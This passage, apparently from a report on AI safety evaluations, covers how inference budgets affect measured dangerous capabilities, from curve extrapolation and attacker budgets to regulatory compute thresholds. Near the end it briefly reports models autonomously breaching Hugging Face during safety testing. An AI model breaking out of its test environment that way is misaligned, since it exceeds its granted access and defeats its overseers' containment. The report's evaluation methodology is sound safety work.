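A capability that only a state can afford today may also become cheap soon. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million now might cost $100 next year. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who analyzed inference scaling as a fellow at the AI safety organization MIRI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell more slowly, by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, a $1 million capability would cost about $14,000 after one year and $190 after two. The rate is very uncertain, since weighted averages of the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000.

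### Gains beyond the compute used in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from more compute. In one, the gains stop at about the most compute the model used on a single task in training. If it never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens in training, raising its budget from 100,000 to a million won't help. In the other, which Tillman calls **compute extrapolation**, the gains continue past that point.

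A few unusually long training tasks could distort this comparison, so Tillman's definition ignores them. It uses an amount *N*, chosen so that tasks using no more than *N* each account for 99% of the training compute. Tillman counts arithmetic operations, but tokens are simpler for a made-up example:

| Tokens per task | Number of tasks | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900,000 | 9 billion |
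| 1 million | 90,000 | 90 billion |
| 100 million | 9 | 0.9 billion |

Tasks of up to 1 million tokens account for 99.1% of the total, so *N* is 1 million, although nine tasks used 100 million.

The **ceiling** is the multiple of *N* at which the score stops rising. The **slope** compares the gains past *N* with what the earlier part of the curve predicted. If *f* is a curve fitted to the results below *N*, the slope at a larger budget *C* is

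*p* = (actual score at *C* − *f*(*N*)) / (*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*))

Suppose the model in the example scores 40 at 1 million tokens, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase up to there:

| Budget | Score predicted by *f* | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 100 million | 60 | 52 | 0.6 |
| 1 billion | 70 | 52 | 0.4 |

The ceiling is about 100 times *N*. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens and extended the line would overestimate the score at a billion by 18 points. Without extrapolating, the evaluator would be off by 30 points. Outside evaluators usually can't tell whether their tests are above or below *N*, because companies don't publish how they divide training compute among tasks.

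Tillman believes that companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably lacked it. Some evidence fits this account. In March 2026, AISI wrote that until recently a larger budget had rarely made a difference in its hacking evaluations, and the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath stopped improving early. But o3, released in April 2025, was still improving at 50 million tokens on hacking exercises.

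Another possible explanation for the newer models' gains is that companies trained them on longer tasks, which would raise *N* without any extrapolation. The growth that Ruiloba Portilla found in the largest useful budget fits either explanation. There is good evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets, but the evidence that they do so by compute extrapolation is weak and will stay weak until a company publishes its *N*.

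Tillman expects higher ceilings in work where a model can easily recognize small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. If so, a ceiling measured on medical questions would poorly predict what the same model could do in a cyberattack.

### Extending the curve

The cheapest way to estimate performance at a larger budget is to fit a curve to the results at smaller ones and extend it. Here are two made-up curves for the same model, where *t* is the budget in millions of tokens:

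- Straight line: score = 30 + 15 × log₁₀ *t*
- Leveling off: score = 60 / (1 + *e*^(−log₁₀ *t*))

| Budget | Straight line | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 16% |
| 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| 10 million | 45% | 44% |
| 100 million | 60% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 75% | 57% |

Up to 10 million tokens, the curves are never much more than a point apart. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, chance alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. At a billion tokens, the curves differ by 18 points. If a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could score 65%, it would have to add them under only one of the curves.

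The straight line has to bend eventually, since it would pass 100% at about 46 billion tokens. Where it bends depends on how many of the unsolved tasks the model could solve with between 10 million and 1 billion tokens, and runs that stop at 10 million provide little evidence of that number.

A test at 100 million tokens would help much more than further runs at 10 million, because the predictions for 100 million differ by 7 points, about three standard errors. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 500 runs at 100 million might cost around $10,000.

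### Starting from shorter tasks

Evaluators can also estimate the budget for a long task from shorter ones, using the power law that links the time a human needs for a task to the tokens a model uses. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, the power law predicts 8 to 20 million for The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour network attack, but no model completed it with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who trusted this estimate and set a limit of 20 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't complete the attack.

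AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that more efficient models may need fewer tokens than the trend predicts. The fit also uses the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it estimates the minimum number of tokens an agent might need and doesn't estimate the probability of success. For some of the most worrying tasks, such as making a new pathogen, evaluators may not have a reliable estimate of how long a human would take, on which to base the prediction.

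A different method suits attackers who spend their budget on many short attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than they test. Suppose a model reveals dangerous information in response to one query in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of catching it, but a billion queries would produce about 10,000 such responses. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behavior and base the forecast on the highest of these probabilities, because the riskiest few queries may account for most of the danger. But the method can't show what happens late in a month-long run, where each step depends on thousands of earlier ones.

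### Finding the smallest informative budget

AISI is working on **minimum informative budgets**, which it plans to define by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the token budget grows. Suppose a model's reach is 30% at 1 million tokens, 45% at 10 million, 52% at 30 million and still 52% at 100 million. The minimum informative budget is then about 30 million tokens, and a low score at 1 million is a poor measure of what the model can do.

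The evaluator had to use 100 million tokens per run to learn that 30 million was enough. Later tests of the same model on similar tasks can use the smaller budget, but the next model may well make good use of a larger one.

Reach can also stop rising and then start again. If an evaluator had run The Last Ones with budgets of 1, 5 and 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks, reach would have been zero each time, and 1 million would have looked like an adequate budget. Scoring each of the attack's 32 steps helps avoid this mistake, because a model that completes more steps with each budget increase hasn't reached its limit.

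### Running a few very large tests

Brown points out that the only certain way to know what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month. Few evaluators can do this often, so they have to choose the tasks carefully. The best tasks are probably those where the model made progress at a smaller budget and success would change the safety rating.

One confirmed success proves that the model can do the task, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it can't. If three runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after ten failures it could be as high as 26%. An evaluator who reports "no successes in three runs" should therefore also give the upper limit.

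Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600, so ten like it would cost $26,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get only days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. These testers can't complete a 19-day run before release. A company could start the longest tests on an earlier version of the model, or continue them after release and revise the safety rating if the model succeeds.

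Longer tests of dangerous abilities also need better containment. Axios reported that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

### What counts as a failed forecast

A forecast is useful only if some result could prove it wrong. Before starting the larger runs, the evaluator should write down the model, the scaffold, the tasks, the budget, and a range that should contain the score 90% of the time.

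In the made-up example, the straight line predicts 60% at 100 million tokens, with a range of about 56% to 64% if we allow only for chance variation between runs. A result of 52% would count as a failed prediction for the straight line, as 61% would for the curve that levels off. An evaluator who can't choose between the curves might give a range of 49% to 64%, which reflects the uncertainty but may be too wide to settle whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

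A single miss doesn't discredit a method, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Out of 20 independent forecasts, two misses would be normal, but six or more would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. A company wastes money on safeguards if its method usually predicts too high a score, and it may release a dangerous model if the predictions are usually too low. If someone later gets a higher score with a better scaffold, that doesn't make the original forecast wrong, but the safety rating based on it may no longer be right.

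Evaluators can practice forecasting on finished runs, without doing new ones. They hide everything after 1 million tokens, forecast the score at 10 million, and compare the forecast with the actual score. But doing this well doesn't guarantee a good forecast from 10 million to a billion, especially if *N* lies in between.

### Choosing a realistic attacker

Almost any model looks dangerous if the budget is unlimited. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a working attack on each attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million independent attempts. To distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the evaluator has to decide who the attacker is and how much they could spend.

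At AISI's average cost, a run of a billion tokens would cost roughly $200. Suppose each such run has a 0.1% chance of completing an attack, and the attacker can tell when it has worked. Only the state's budget in this table comes from Brown; the others are assumptions:

| Attacker | Budget | Runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 500 | 39% |
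| State | $10 million | 50,000 | almost 100% |

Every row describes the same model, so a report that just called it "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead some readers. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti argues that safety claims should include the conditions under which they hold. Here, the claim might be that an amateur with $1,000 is very unlikely to complete the attack using this model and scaffold.

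Cerruti also argues that a large payoff can justify heavy spending on an attack. Here the cost per success is $200/0.001, or $200,000. A thief who expected to steal $50,000 would lose money on average, while one who expected $1 million would make a large profit. This reasoning applies to attackers who want money, but terrorists and states may accept a loss. For them, evaluators need to estimate the attacker's resources, which may be secret if the attacker is a state.

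*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that evaluators can probably elicit more capability from a model than amateurs can, but may not elicit as much as a state could. It adds that sophisticated attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly, as long as AI doesn't greatly exceed human ability. This is less reassuring now that models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century.

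A single budget can't represent all these attackers. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the capability curve, because the high end shows what well-resourced attackers could achieve and the low end shows how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

### What rules and companies require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring realistic budgets. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including by adjusting test-time compute. They also agree to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve and to give evaluators enough compute for long and repeated runs. However, the code doesn't require a capability curve or set a minimum number of tokens or dollars, so a company that tests at $100 per task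 and one that tests at $10,000 could both say they had matched a realistic attacker.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, is less specific. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarize the results when they release a new model. It leaves the method to developers and doesn't mention inference budgets.

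Companies' own frameworks can be just as vague about money. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says that evaluations should approximate what the adversary in the company's threat model could elicit from the AI model, but it doesn't say how much that adversary would spend. If Brown is right that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, they fall far short of that aim when the adversary is a state.

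### Do training-compute thresholds still work?

Many rules use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10²⁶, and California's law uses the same number along with a revenue threshold. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that such thresholds become less useful if developers improve performance by using more compute after training, because a model below the threshold could then perform like one above it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about all "non-model gains", which include better systems around the model as well as more inference compute.

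How much this weakens the thresholds depends on how much inference compute can replace training compute. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated that developers could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. Ruiloba Portilla's newer estimate at MIRI puts the increase needed for the same saving at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the token counts given for it imply only 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 14 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300.

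Ruiloba Portilla considers Ord's worry that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. If the exchange rate held over that whole range, this would take about 3,000 times as many tokens if matching each tenfold increase in training compute took 14 times as many, or 16,000 times as many if it took 25. Ruiloba Portilla doubts the rate would hold, because scores leveled off in every period studied, and concludes that the thresholds are still useful.

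The data on harder work support this. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, and the larger, trained with nine times as much compute, gained about five times as much per extra token on a benchmark of scientific programming. But most of the data come from ordinary benchmark runs, which are much shorter than the runs in this report, so they don't show where a long agentic run with a good scaffold would level off.

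Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about developers using inference during training. A company can let a model reason for a long time, train a new model on the best results, and repeat the process. The data contain no direct evidence that companies do this in a continuing loop, but falling inference costs make it easier.

The thresholds may already be missing some capable models. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* quoted Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations and often "considerably less". A commenter replied that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. A rule that applied only to models above 10²⁶ would still have missed most of that year's Claude models, while the EU's lower threshold would probably have caught more.

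Ord notes that heavy inference also limits how widely anyone can use a model. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. This makes a stolen model less valuable to someone who wants to run a large business on it. The limit offers much less protection against someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, because that person can use all their compute on a handful of tasks.
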